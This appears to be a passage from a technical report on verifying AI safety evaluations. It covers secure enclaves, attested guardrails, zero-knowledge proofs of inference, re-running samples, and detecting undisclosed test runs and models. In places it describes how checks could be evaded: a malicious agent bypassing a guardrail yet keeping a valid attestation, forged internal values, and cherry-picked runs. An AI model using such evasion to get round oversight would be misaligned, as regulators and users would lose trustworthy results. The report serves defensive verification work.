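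Each organisation first uploaded a mock version of its secret file, with the same format but invented contents. A researcher could use the mock files to write the evaluation code without seeing the real ones. Both organisations then read and approved the code. The enclave received the real files through an encrypted channel, and the researcher who had started the test got the result.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. The computer transferred the files, ran the test and delivered the results in only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the computation. Participants asked for a simpler sign that everything was in order, like the lock icon in a web browser. The trial also left the model's architecture visible to the outside researcher, which was harmless for GPT-2 but wouldn't be for a secret model.

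### The double-blind pilot

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot in which both sides had real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents it mainly as a way to stop models from seeing test questions in advance. When an outside evaluator uses a developer's API, the developer receives the questions in plain text, and those questions could end up in a later model's training data. According to Trask and colleagues' paper on the pilot, earlier research found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it examined.

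The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran on one H100 GPU and an Intel processor in Google's cloud. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that two outside evaluators tested it, one after the other. AVERI, a nonprofit that studies how to verify AI systems, first used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

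In the design, one side rents the enclave and can switch it off but has no other special power over it. Each side asks for a signed report, checks it and uploads its files. The enclave runs the code only after both sides have approved it.

Approval is harder when the code is secret. The evaluators needed to know that Google's code wouldn't copy their prompts out of the enclave, while Google didn't want to reveal how its model works. Trask and colleagues propose that the code's owner show most of it and black out the sensitive lines. A program then confirms that the hidden lines use only functions from an approved list, such as basic arithmetic on tables of numbers. None of these functions can send data anywhere, so the evaluators know the hidden lines can't leak their prompts, even without reading those lines. An evaluator can hide part of its own method from the developer in the same way.

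The paper acknowledges that the pilot fell short of this design in several respects. Google's model relied on the company's own software components, and replacing them with public ones would have taken too much work. The evaluators therefore couldn't inspect or approve all the code, and AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system, but each build also uses Google's private signing keys, so outsiders can't reproduce it exactly. Google's own service also signed and verified the attestation report.

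These gaps are more serious in combination. Trask and colleagues say that an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude against them. In the pilot, Google was the cloud provider, the developer of the model being tested, and the company from which the evaluators wanted to hide their prompts. It also supplied code the evaluators couldn't read, an operating system they couldn't rebuild, and the service that confirmed both. There is no sign that Google misused any of this, but a regulator who suspected a developer of cheating would want a different company in at least some of those roles.

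The pilot also didn't produce a compliance record. AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them outside the attested computation. The paper reports no scores and describes no public record that binds a score to the hashes of the model and the prompts. It also mentions version 1.0 of the benchmark in one passage and version 1.4 in another, an ambiguity that a signed hash of the prompts would have prevented.

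The pilot was meant to keep the prompts and the weights secret, so these limitations don't mean it failed. It also showed that a large developer would put a commercial model in an enclave with another party's test, which the 2024 trial couldn't show. A later version could fairly easily add a signed record of the hashes and answers. Grading inside the enclave would be simple for multiple-choice questions but harder for open-ended answers that need a human judge.

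Larger models would be a bigger engineering problem. Flash Lite, which Isaac and colleagues call "frontier class", ran on a single GPU, but Trask and colleagues expect models with trillions of parameters to need many secure machines working together. According to the account of the 2024 trial, the timing of messages between GPUs in such a group could reveal information about the model. Trask and colleagues nevertheless say the main bottleneck is now the time people need for legal agreements and code review, rather than computing speed.

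### Audits with several parties

A real audit may involve more than a developer and an evaluator. One company might supply the weights, another the safety filter, a university the test and a government agency the pass mark. *Cove*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that researchers have so far built a new protocol for each such arrangement and had to re-establish the whole chain of trust each time. It proposes standard building blocks, each an attested computation, that engineers can join into longer workflows.

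Three applications combine the blocks. In the first, a user receives answers with proof that the model has a certain capability. The second is a confidential benchmark like the one in *Attestable Audits*. In the third, two parties verify each other's capabilities, which might interest rival companies or states when neither wants to reveal its results first. *Cove* demonstrates a complete run only for the confidential benchmark, so there is less evidence that the more complex workflows are practical.

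The demonstration uses Intel TDX through dstack, an open-source platform for running programs in enclaves. zkSecurity audited dstack and noted that one part of the build process still trusted software under the host's control. It also recommended further audits of several components it had not reviewed. dstack's developers may have fixed such problems since, but a verifier still has more to check with each additional layer of software.

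When several programs run in one enclave, a list of their hashes doesn't control which data each program can read. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) discusses Cocos AI, a platform whose attestation can include a manifest of the programs, datasets and participants in a joint computation. The manifest doesn't restrict how data moves between these components, so a university's grading program could be listed with the correct hash and still read the developer's weights. The paper's own design adds verifiable rules about which components may exchange data and what may leave the enclave.

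### Proving that a safeguard ran

Attestable Audits ties each answer to a tested model, whereas Jin and colleagues' Proof-of-Guardrail ties it to a safeguard. Proof-of-Guardrail suits developers who change their AI agents often, because they don't have to repeat a full audit after every change.

The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program that handles all of the agent's input and output. The enclave measures the wrapper at startup, and the developer then loads its private agent. When a user sends a message x, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and produces a response r. The chip signs the wrapper's measurement together with a hash of x and r, and the user can check this attestation without contacting the developer. If a developer promised a guardrail and then switched it off, it would have no valid attestation for its responses.

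Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They changed a line of the guardrail's code ten times, and made 100 random changes to attestations and another 100 to responses. Verification detected every change. The enclave slowed responses and guardrail checks by 25% to 38%. Creating an attestation took about a tenth of a second, and verifying one took about 5 milliseconds. Renting the machine cost $0.192 per hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary server that could run the same agent, though the difference is only about $130 a month.

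In these tests, much of the system ran outside the enclave. The agent used GPT-5.1, which ran on outside servers. The guardrail for harmful content, a separate AI model called Llama Guard 3, also ran outside, behind another company's API. The attestation therefore proved that the wrapper sent the message to a particular address for checking, but not which model answered. A verifier can see in the public code which outside services the wrapper uses, but has to decide whether to trust them.

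The enclave doesn't measure the agent, which creates another risk. If the wrapper had a flaw that let the agent run commands inside the enclave, a malicious agent could bypass the guardrail and still receive a valid attestation. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only text, such as prompts, which the machine can't execute as a program.

The guardrail's quality matters at least as much. In one test, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe examples, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. A user could receive valid proof that a guardrail had checked an answer, even if the guardrail had wrongly let that answer through.

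### Who must be trusted

An enclave doesn't remove the need for trust, but it moves some of it from the developer to other parties.

| Party | What others trust it to do | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Protect its keys and certify only genuine chips | Valid reports of tests that never ran |
| Operator of the machine | Keep intruders away from the hardware | Someone reads the weights or alters the test |
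| Verification service | Check reports honestly | A false report passes |
| Code reviewers | Notice leaks and grading errors | The approved program gives a wrong score |
| Evaluator | Write a sound test and grade it fairly | A correct record of a worthless test |

The chip maker is the hardest party to avoid trusting. Anyone who obtains a chip's private key, or who can certify a new key, can sign a report of any test on any model without running the test. A regulator in one country may also hesitate to rely on a chip maker in a rival country. Gloria Z considers the inability to inspect hardware the biggest problem with enclaves, at least for agreements between states.

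One company can hold more than one of these roles. On Nitro Enclaves, Amazon owns the cloud, makes the secure hardware and signs the attestations, so users of Schnabl and colleagues' prototype must trust Amazon for all three. The Google pilot used chips made by Intel and NVIDIA, so Google did not hold every role.

In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* for running private models on its hardware, a separate "assurance authority" holds the list of approved hashes and releases the key that decrypts the weights only after checking the hardware's report. For a safety evaluation, a regulator or an independent auditor could take that role. Then the developer couldn't swap in different test software without the authority noticing, although the authority might approve a flawed program by mistake.

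Researchers have also shown that attackers with physical access to a machine can break the protection of some enclaves. Data centres use cameras and locked cages to keep attackers out, but these measures don't stop a developer that owns the data centre, so such a developer would be a poor choice to operate the enclave used to evaluate its own models. An independent data centre would be better, even though the developer would have to send it encrypted weights.

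When someone discovers a software flaw, chip makers release a patch with a new version number. Gloria Z recommends that verifiers treat older versions as insecure as soon as a patch appears. This is straightforward for a chat service, which can update and produce a new report the same day. But an evaluation record may come from a version that looked safe at the time and was found a year later to have a serious flaw. The regulator would then have to ask whether the developer could have known about the flaw when it ran the test, and might have to order a new test.

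For the longer term, Gloria Z points to projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which publish the designs of security chips so that outsiders can examine them. Some of these designs are already in commercial products. But a public design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, because outsiders can see little of the fabrication process.

An attestation also gives no information about the operator's other machines. An operator can run one enclave that follows every rule and a second with a different model and no safeguards, and the first enclave's report will still be valid. An inspector who wants to know what a whole data centre is doing would have to account for every chip, for example by comparing the declared work with power use. A user has an easier task, because she can reject any answer without a valid attestation.

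Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on secure hardware from several makers. A regulator who distrusted Amazon could then rely on the attestation from Intel or AMD, and a forger would have to compromise every maker's hardware to deceive everyone. This would put the developer's secrets at greater risk, because each machine would hold a copy of the weights and an attacker could steal them by breaking into any one.

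## Mathematical proofs of evaluation results, and checking by re-running samples

An attestation from a secure enclave is convincing only to people who trust the chip maker and the machine's operator. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require trust in either. The developer can run a test on its own computers and still prove to a regulator that a particular model gave particular answers, without revealing the weights. An employee who invented results could sign them with the company's key but couldn't compute a valid proof of them, because finding a proof of a false statement is infeasible. The main drawback is the amount of computation, so researchers have also developed checks that need less computation but provide less certainty.

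### What a proof establishes

Let f be the model's architecture, W its weights, x a question and y the answer. The developer proves that it knows weights W, with the published hash H(W), for which

f(x, W) = y

The regulator sees x, y and H(W), but not W. A proof system is *sound* if a dishonest developer has only a negligible chance of proving a false statement. It is *zero-knowledge* if the proof reveals nothing about W except that the statement is true. A system prompt counts as part of x. A separate safety filter lies outside f, so it would need its own proof.

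Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Language models spend most of their time multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose A has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and B has the rows (1, 4) and (2, 1). Their product has the rows (4, 9) and (6, 3), but a dishonest developer claims that the second row is (6, 5). The regulator picks two random numbers, r = (3, 7), and multiplies step by step:

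- B times r gives (31, 13), and A times that gives (75, 39)
- The claimed product times r gives (75, 53)

The results differ, so the claim is false, and she has learned this without multiplying A by B. The false product would have passed only if her second random number had been 0. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while her check takes about 50 million.

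In this example the regulator can see both matrices. In a real proof, the developer first commits to the weights and all the intermediate values, much as it would by publishing a hash. The random numbers usually come from hashing those commitments, so the developer can't choose convenient ones. The regulator can then check the equations, called constraints, without seeing the committed values.

### From single answers to a score

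In 2024 South and colleagues presented what they describe as the first end-to-end demonstration of such proofs for evaluating arbitrary machine learning models. Their method has four steps.

1. *Setup.* Software translates the model into constraints and produces two keys. The developer needs the large proving key pk to make proofs, and anyone can check them with the small verification key vk.
2. *Witness.* The developer runs the test in the normal way. For each question it saves a witness, which contains the question, the answer and the hash of the weights. This adds almost nothing to the cost.
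3. *Proof.* For each witness, the developer computes a proof π = Prove(pk, W, x, y). This is the slow step.
4. *Aggregation.* The developer combines the proofs into a proof of the score.

The simplest way to combine the proofs is to publish them all with the model's answers, so that readers can calculate the score themselves. Readers can also look for problems that don't show in the average, such as face recognition that works much better on white men than on other people. But competitors could train a copy of the model on the published answers, and the answers to a bioweapons test might be dangerous.

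Alternatively, the developer can make one more proof showing that every individual proof is valid, that all of them contain the same H(W), and that the grading rule gives the stated score. Only the score becomes public. This works well for multiple-choice questions. If the test asks the model to write a program, the final proof must also cover running that program, which South and colleagues consider much harder. If a second AI model grades the answers, the developer would also have to prove the grader's computation.

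The proof system that South and colleagues used also requires some trust in its setup. Its public parameters are made from secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Many people therefore contribute randomness in a public ceremony, and the parameters are safe as long as at least one of them destroys their share.

### Predict first, prove later

Because the witness contains everything needed for the proof, the developer can publish its answers immediately and prove them later. South and colleagues call this "predict, then prove". A developer could release its scores on launch day and the proofs a few weeks afterwards. But a developer that skipped the test before release could run it a month later and produce an equally valid proof. The proof shows when the test was run only if an outside log has already dated the answers.

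After release, a user can also challenge an answer by sending the provider her question and the answer she received. The provider then has to prove that the model with the published hash can produce that answer. Proving every answer would take far too much computation, but the provider doesn't know which answers users will challenge, so it risks being caught each time it substitutes another model. South and colleagues suggest paying users a reward to cover their costs when the provider fails to produce a proof.

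A successful reply to a challenge shows only that the provider has a model that gives this answer, not that this model answered the user. A substitute that is cheaper to run often gives the same answer to an easy question. Many varied challenges would make consistent substitution very hard to hide.

### What a proof costs

The most computationally demanding model to prove in the 2024 experiments was nanoGPT, a language model with only 250,000 parameters. Proving one inference took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes, and verifying the proof took 2.69 seconds. The proving key was 219 GB. The resources needed grow roughly in proportion to the number of constraints, and South and colleagues found that memory for the proving key was the main limit on model size.

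Proof systems built for language models have since become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of one of them, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B, a model about 28,000 times as large as nanoGPT. One proof took 388.3 seconds on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card.

Suppose a developer tests this model on 500 multiple-choice questions, each with a one-token answer. The proofs would take 500 × 388.3 = 194,150 seconds, or about 54 hours on one card, which is tolerable before a release. If each answer has 500 tokens and every token needs a separate proof, the proofs would take about three years. An agent test, in which the model uses tools to complete long tasks, might have 100 tasks of 50,000 tokens each, and its proofs would take more than 60 years. The proofs can run in parallel because the answers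 already exist, so a thousand cards would cut the three years to about 27 hours and the 60 years to about three weeks.

Newer systems prove a whole answer at once instead of token by token. Once an answer is complete, a model can process all of its tokens in one pass, and the proof only has to show that each token is the one the model would have chosen after the previous ones. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) used such a method in *DeepProve* to prove answers from GPT-2 at about 174 tokens per minute, and from Google's Gemma 3 at 86. At the GPT-2 rate, proving 500 answers of 500 tokens each would take about a day, but GPT-2 doesn't need safety testing.

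Some published proving times are projections. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) splits a model into layers, proves each layer separately and links the proofs with hashes, so that each layer's output must be the next layer's input. Proving a complete layer with a width of 128 numbers took 94 seconds on a single ordinary processor. Wang projects that the smallest GPT-2, which has a width of 768, would take about 68 seconds per layer on a GPU, or about 14 minutes for all twelve layers, but the paper reports no measurements above a width of 128.

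The biggest advance so far came in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system by Anthropic and researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. With one H100 GPU and 24 processor cores, FlashProve proved about 110 tokens per second. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), which cites Anthropic's technical report.

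The Israeli company Attestable announced in August that it had solved the problem of practical zero-knowledge proofs, which it said were "considered impossible". noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* compares this announcement with the company's own technical post, which is more cautious. In the post, Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100, calls these "alpha results" and doesn't name the proof system. It has published no code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurements or check that the proofs are sound. The figures may be accurate, but they come from the company and haven't been reviewed.

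| System | Model and hardware | What it proves | Proving speed | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | One token | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds |
| zkLLM, measured by Anchuri and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, one RTX 3090 | One pass through the model | 388 seconds | 2.36 seconds |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | A whole answer | 174 tokens per minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds for the models tested |
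| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, one H100 | Up to 1,024 tokens of an integer version | 110 tokens per second | 17 seconds |
| Attestable (unreviewed) | Gemma 4 31B, one H100 | Up to 16,000 tokens, partly in integers | 53 to 77 tokens per second | 0.16 to 0.65 seconds |

### What the fastest proofs leave out

At FlashProve's speed, a developer could prove 500 exchanges of 1,024 tokens in about 78 minutes on one GPU. The regulator would need about 2 hours and 20 minutes to check them one after another, and would have to download more than 9 GB of proofs. Both are manageable. Proving takes 72 to 94 times the GPU time of running the same model normally, but the developer has to do it only for the test, not for every customer's request.

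The restrictions matter more than the price. The 1,024-token limit covers both the question and the answer, which rules out most agent tests. Even without that limit, a proof of the model's tokens wouldn't show that a website or program actually returned the output in the record.

FlashProve's proofs also cover a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the highest-scoring token. Commercial services normally use floating-point numbers, which are rounded decimals, and pick tokens partly at random. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the integer version, and none matched it at every token. A rule that tolerates some differences gives a weaker guarantee.

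A developer therefore can't test its ordinary model and then prove the results with FlashProve. It would have to run the safety test on the integer version, then either release that version or show that the two versions behave alike. Ticong reports that Anthropic has announced no plans to use FlashProve in its commercial Claude services.

The software also needs to be checked. The team wrote formal proofs that the protocol is sound, and a slow reference verifier that follows them. The fast verifier has agreed with the slow one in every test but has no formal guarantee. Help Net Security notes that someone still has to check by hand that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code all describe the same system.

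### Opening random parts of a computation

Anchuri and colleagues' method does not require the developer to prove every step. The developer first publishes the root of a Merkle tree of the model's weights. When the model answers a question, the developer records the value of every neuron, the small units that make up the network, and publishes the root of a Merkle tree of those values.

The regulator then picks a random neuron in the last layer. The developer has to reveal its value aⱼ, the values aᵢ of the neurons that feed into it, and the weights wᵢⱼ that connect them. She checks that

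aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ)

where φ is a fixed function. Next she picks one of the feeding neurons at random and repeats the check, continuing back to the input. She follows a whole path because the early layers of two models often behave almost identically. Checking one random neuron could easily miss a substitution that shows up only in the later layers.

For Llama-2-7B, committing to all the values took 5.8 milliseconds, while the full zkLLM proof took 388.3 seconds. The opened values and weights came to about 3.4 MB. In experiments, the check distinguished Llama-2-7B from its chat version, even though their weights are very similar. Anchuri and colleagues tried to forge matching values for a false answer, and all their attempts failed.

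But their formal security argument covers only a provider that honestly runs a different model. A provider that invents an answer and then adjusts as few neurons as possible is much harder to catch. If it changes one neuron in a layer of 4,096, a single random path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through that neuron. The regulator would need to check more than 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of finding it. Anchuri and colleagues leave full protection for language models as an open problem.

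This makes the method better suited to detecting a swapped model than a falsified safety result, since a developer falsifying a result might want to change only a few embarrassing answers. The method also isn't zero-knowledge, because every check reveals some of the weights.

### Re-running a random sample

A regulator who has access to the weights can check an answer without any such proof by asking the model the same question again. She doesn't have to repeat the whole test. If a fraction f of the results are false and she checks k of them at random, the chance that she finds at least one is

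1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If the developer faked 5% of the results and she checks 60, this gives 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If it faked only 1%, the same 60 checks would catch it about 45% of the time, and she would need 299 for a 95% chance. If it replaced only the most alarming answer out of 500, a sample of 60 would miss the change 88% of the time. For dangers that one answer can reveal, she should rerun the whole test or add the most important questions to her sample.

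The developer must commit to all its answers before it learns which ones the checker will check. It could commit with a signed Merkle root, and a public random number could then determine the sample.

Sampling also reduces proving time. Proving 60 of the 500 one-token answers with zkLLM would take about six and a half hours, instead of 54 hours for all 500. *VeriLLM* (2025) instead has verifiers routinely re-run randomly selected parts of the computation, and can require a zero-knowledge proof if there is a dispute.

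### When an honest rerun gives a different answer

The comparison is difficult because a model often gives different answers to the same question, even when it always picks the highest-scoring token. This happens because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

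The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the server is handling at once. A different order can slightly change the result, which can change one token, and every later token is then generated from different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same question on the model Qwen3-235B produced 80 different answers. A regulator who required identical answers when re-running samples would accuse many honest developers.

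Karvonen and colleagues give the model the developer's finished answer and calculate, at each position, which token it would have generated next. One disagreement therefore doesn't affect the rest of the comparison. This is also faster than generating the answer again, because the model can process all the positions together.

The remaining problem is that models choose tokens partly at random. In one common method, the software adds a random number gᵢ to the score ℓᵢ of each possible token, multiplied by the temperature T, and picks the token with the highest total:

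ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

If the developer and the regulator use the same seed, they get the same random numbers. Suppose the regulator calculates totals of 2.40 for "yes", 2.39 for "no" and 0.50 for "perhaps". If the developer's record has "no", the difference of 0.01 could easily come from rounding. If it has "perhaps", the difference of 1.90 suggests another model, different settings or an invented answer. The regulator averages these differences over many tokens and compares the result with runs known to be honest.

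In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a model quantized to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. It also detected wrong seeds and simulated software bugs, so it can reveal honest mistakes as well as fraud. Small changes were harder to detect when the two sides used different GPUs. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the normal variation between chips partly hid an increase in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

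The seed has to come from a source the developer can't control, such as the public random number described earlier. Otherwise the developer could try many seeds and submit the run with the safest answers, and every token would still match in the re-run.

Another approach compares the model's internal values instead of its choice of tokens. Ong's *TOPLOC* compresses these values to 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could write any text, feed it to the genuine model and record the resulting values. An employee could do this with 500 invented refusals, and the compressed values would match even though the model had never refused. A regulator checking safety results therefore has to check the choice of tokens as well.

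### Choosing a method

Re-running a sample is probably the best choice if a regulator can obtain the weights, or run code on them in a place the developer accepts. It takes little computation, works with ordinary floating-point models and doesn't require the developer to change how it runs its tests. Zero-knowledge proofs are more attractive when the developer won't give anyone such access, or when many outsiders who don't trust each other want to check the same result. For those who accept its trust assumptions, an enclave is currently better than a proof for long tests of secret models.

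The table leaves out timing, completeness and adequacy. All four methods need an outside log or random number to establish timing, and none can establish completeness or adequacy.

| Method | Who must be trusted | Cost | Model size reached | Parts of the claim it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | Chip maker, machine operator, code reviewers | About 10% slower on the same processors, in the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues | A commercial model on one GPU | Execution, identity and result; deployment match if the public service also runs in an enclave |
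| Zero-knowledge proof | Authors of the proof software; in some systems, at least one participant in the setup | 72 to 94 times the normal GPU time with FlashProve | 400 billion parameters, as an integer version | Execution, identity and result; deployment match for each public answer the provider proves |
| Random openings | Authors of the checking software; the provider not to forge values cleverly | 5.8 milliseconds to commit, and about 3.4 MB per check | 7 billion parameters | Identity, if the substitute model behaves differently |
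| Re-running a sample | Whoever re-runs it and holds the weights | About 12% of the original test for 60 answers out of 500, or less | 30 billion parameters in the DiFR tests, with no fixed limit | Execution, identity and result, with a probability that depends on the sample |

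## Results and models that were never disclosed

A developer can prove every score in its system card and still mislead a regulator by leaving out the runs that went badly. A proof artifact records only one event, such as a particular model giving particular answers to a test. If the same model had failed the same test earlier, every hash and signature in the record would be the same. To rule out a failed run, the regulator would have to know what else the developer's computers did.

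### Failed runs left out

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 1% of questions about pathogens, which is too often for a safe release. The test has 160 such questions, and the model passes if none of its answers is dangerous. It will pass a single run with probability 0.99¹⁶⁰, or about one time in five. If the developer runs the test ten times with different random seeds, the chance of at least one pass is

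1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

The developer then publishes the passing run and deletes the others. The published run would pass every check in the earlier sections, because the model did give 160 harmless answers in a row.

This arithmetic assumes the attempts are independent, which is roughly true if they differ only in the model's random choice of words. Repetition wouldn't help a model that always gives a dangerous answer to question 12.

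A regulator who knew about all ten runs could pool their 1,600 answers, find about 16 dangerous ones, and refuse to pass the model. She could also demand a longer test. With 380 questions, the same model would pass a single run about 2% of the time, and at least one of ten runs only about 20% of the time. But to choose the right length, she has to know how many attempts the developer made.

Developers also have good reasons to repeat a test. The grading software may crash, or the team may fix the model after a failure and test it again. Staff who leave a run out of the results may sincerely believe it was faulty, though they will probably look harder for faults in a failure than in a pass.

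### Private variants

The best-known case of selective reporting is the one on Chatbot Arena mentioned earlier. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, identified the developer with 27 private variants as Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. They counted each company's anonymous models in a sample they collected of the site's contests from January to March 2025. Google came second with 10. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate ranking for models that process images, bringing its total to 43.

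The ranking is based on votes, so every score contains some luck. If β̂ₖ is the measured score of variant k, then for two or more variants

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂ₙ)] > E[β̂ₖ]

The highest of several noisy scores is on average higher than any one variant's score. To show this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted one model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

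LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects much of this. The company, which runs the site, says its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may submit variants. It notes that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap and that the study's simulation used an arbitrary variance. It estimates that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this advantage shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

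The criticism of the simulation is fair. The study also reports its results inconsistently, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. But overlapping intervals don't refute the main objection, because a developer that picks its highest score benefits from this noise. If the published ranges are 95% intervals, each copy's score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 22 points too high on average. LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 tests would fit a standard error of about 5 points. Much of the dispute over the size of the effect may therefore be about how noisy the scores are. Neither side is neutral, since several of the study's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the ranking, and LMArena needs people to trust it.

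LMArena's strongest point is that new votes remove the luck from the chosen variant's score. A regulator could do the same by testing the variant on new questions after the developer has picked it. That wouldn't help if the developer tuned the variant for the test and released something else. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised to appeal to human voters. According to The Decoder, the ordinary version did significantly worse.

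A developer that tests 27 variants for safety and releases the one with the fewest dangerous answers has probably made a good choice, but the regulator still needs the other 26 results to judge how much the winning score means. If all 27 gave dangerous answers 1% of the time, there would be a 99.8% chance that at least one passed the 160-question test.

### Models that nobody declared

A developer may also leave a model out of its reports. A company that trains a model for its own staff and never tests it can still truthfully say "we test every model before release", because it never released that one. California requires developers to submit confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but an official who reads the summaries can't tell whether they omit a model.

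Outsiders can't fingerprint a model they can't access, and they have no released file to compare with a hash. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that checks of public products would miss private uses such as disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks and unsafe research.

### Registering the plan in advance

Drug trials have a similar problem. Since 2005 many medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless its organisers entered it in a public register before the first patient joined. A developer could register a safety test in the same way by logging the hash of its plan before the test begins. The plan would fix the model weights, the questions, the pass mark, the number of runs and what happens if the software crashes.

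The plan should also name a future random number, such as the one a public beacon will publish at noon next Tuesday. Only a run with a seed calculated from that number would count. The developer could do as many practice runs as it liked, but passing one by luck wouldn't improve its chance of passing the official run. If the plan allowed one run, the unsafe model's chance of passing would fall from 89% to 20%.

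A dishonest developer could get around this by registering ten plans for ten different days and revealing only the one that worked, since the log contains only hashes. The register would therefore have to show how many plans each developer had filed and treat any plan without a result as a failure. A developer could also use rehearsals to find which variant does best on the particular questions. To prevent that, the evaluator could use the same random number to draw the questions from a larger secret pool.

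The necessary logs and beacons already exist, but none of the American laws described earlier requires developers to register a test. The closest equivalent is the framework that large developers publish under SB 53. It describes their assessments in advance, but they can rewrite it later.

Registration would require a developer to stop changing the model before the official test and to accept a pass mark before seeing any official results. This would inconvenience teams that test a new snapshot every few days. A regulator could limit the burden by requiring registration only for tests that support a release decision.

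### Numbering every run

If every run had a serial number, a regulator who received run 10 could ask for runs 1 to 9. The developer would have to produce them or explain the gap.

Numbering evaluation runs can expose undisclosed results only if the developer can't control the counter. Otherwise, the developer could start ten copies of the same enclave, each of which would number its first run 1. An outside party therefore has to issue the numbers, using a single count for all of the developer's models. If each model had its own count, the developer could restart it at 1 by changing the last bit of one weight, which would give the file a new hash without noticeably changing the model's behaviour.

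Even then, the developer could run the test on a machine that wasn't connected to the counter. Baker and colleagues propose building the record-keeping into AI chips. Each chip would sign a certificate of what it computed. Secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, would prevent the owner from deleting or skipping a certificate. Engineers have published a limited version of these certificates, but the version that records everything is only an outline.

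The developer would have to use chips whose record-keeping it couldn't switch off, and current security features are probably too weak for that. Hardware flaws often can't be repaired after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million NVIDIA H100 chips, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

### Letting only the evaluator start a run

A developer can't secretly repeat a test if it has never seen the questions. The double-blind pilot described earlier kept the questions hidden from Google, so Google couldn't have run the same test in advance. It could still have written similar questions, but a good score on those would be weaker evidence that the model would pass.

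Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, already limits developers' control over some of its tests. Its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, doesn't allow a test of a public model to be stopped or paused once it has started, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is. If a model isn't public yet, the developer can withdraw it from testing at any time, and Arena shares the results only with the developer. Developers may still test several variants this way. If one later becomes public, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

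A developer can also have a model listed shortly before its public release. The developer must then confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. If this self-declaration is false, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can be tested again.

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena permanently publish every result, including those of private variants, and limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. They accepted that there are valid reasons for private testing. Those reasons are stronger in safety work, because a cautious company might test less if every failure became public. An evaluator could instead send all results, including those of withdrawn models, to the regulator in confidence.

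The developer would have to give up control of the timetable and let an outsider test an unreleased model. It could still approach several evaluators and publish only the most favourable report, unless each evaluator had to tell the regulator when it started testing. An evaluator also can't test a model it doesn't know about.

### Accounting for all large-scale computing

Training and running a large model takes many specialised chips, so a regulator could look for undeclared models by asking what all the chips were doing. Baker and colleagues divide this work into checking the uses that a developer has declared and detecting the uses that it hasn't. Each half contains two tasks:

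| | Task | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Declared uses | Confirm that the models and outputs came about as declared | The developer invented a result |
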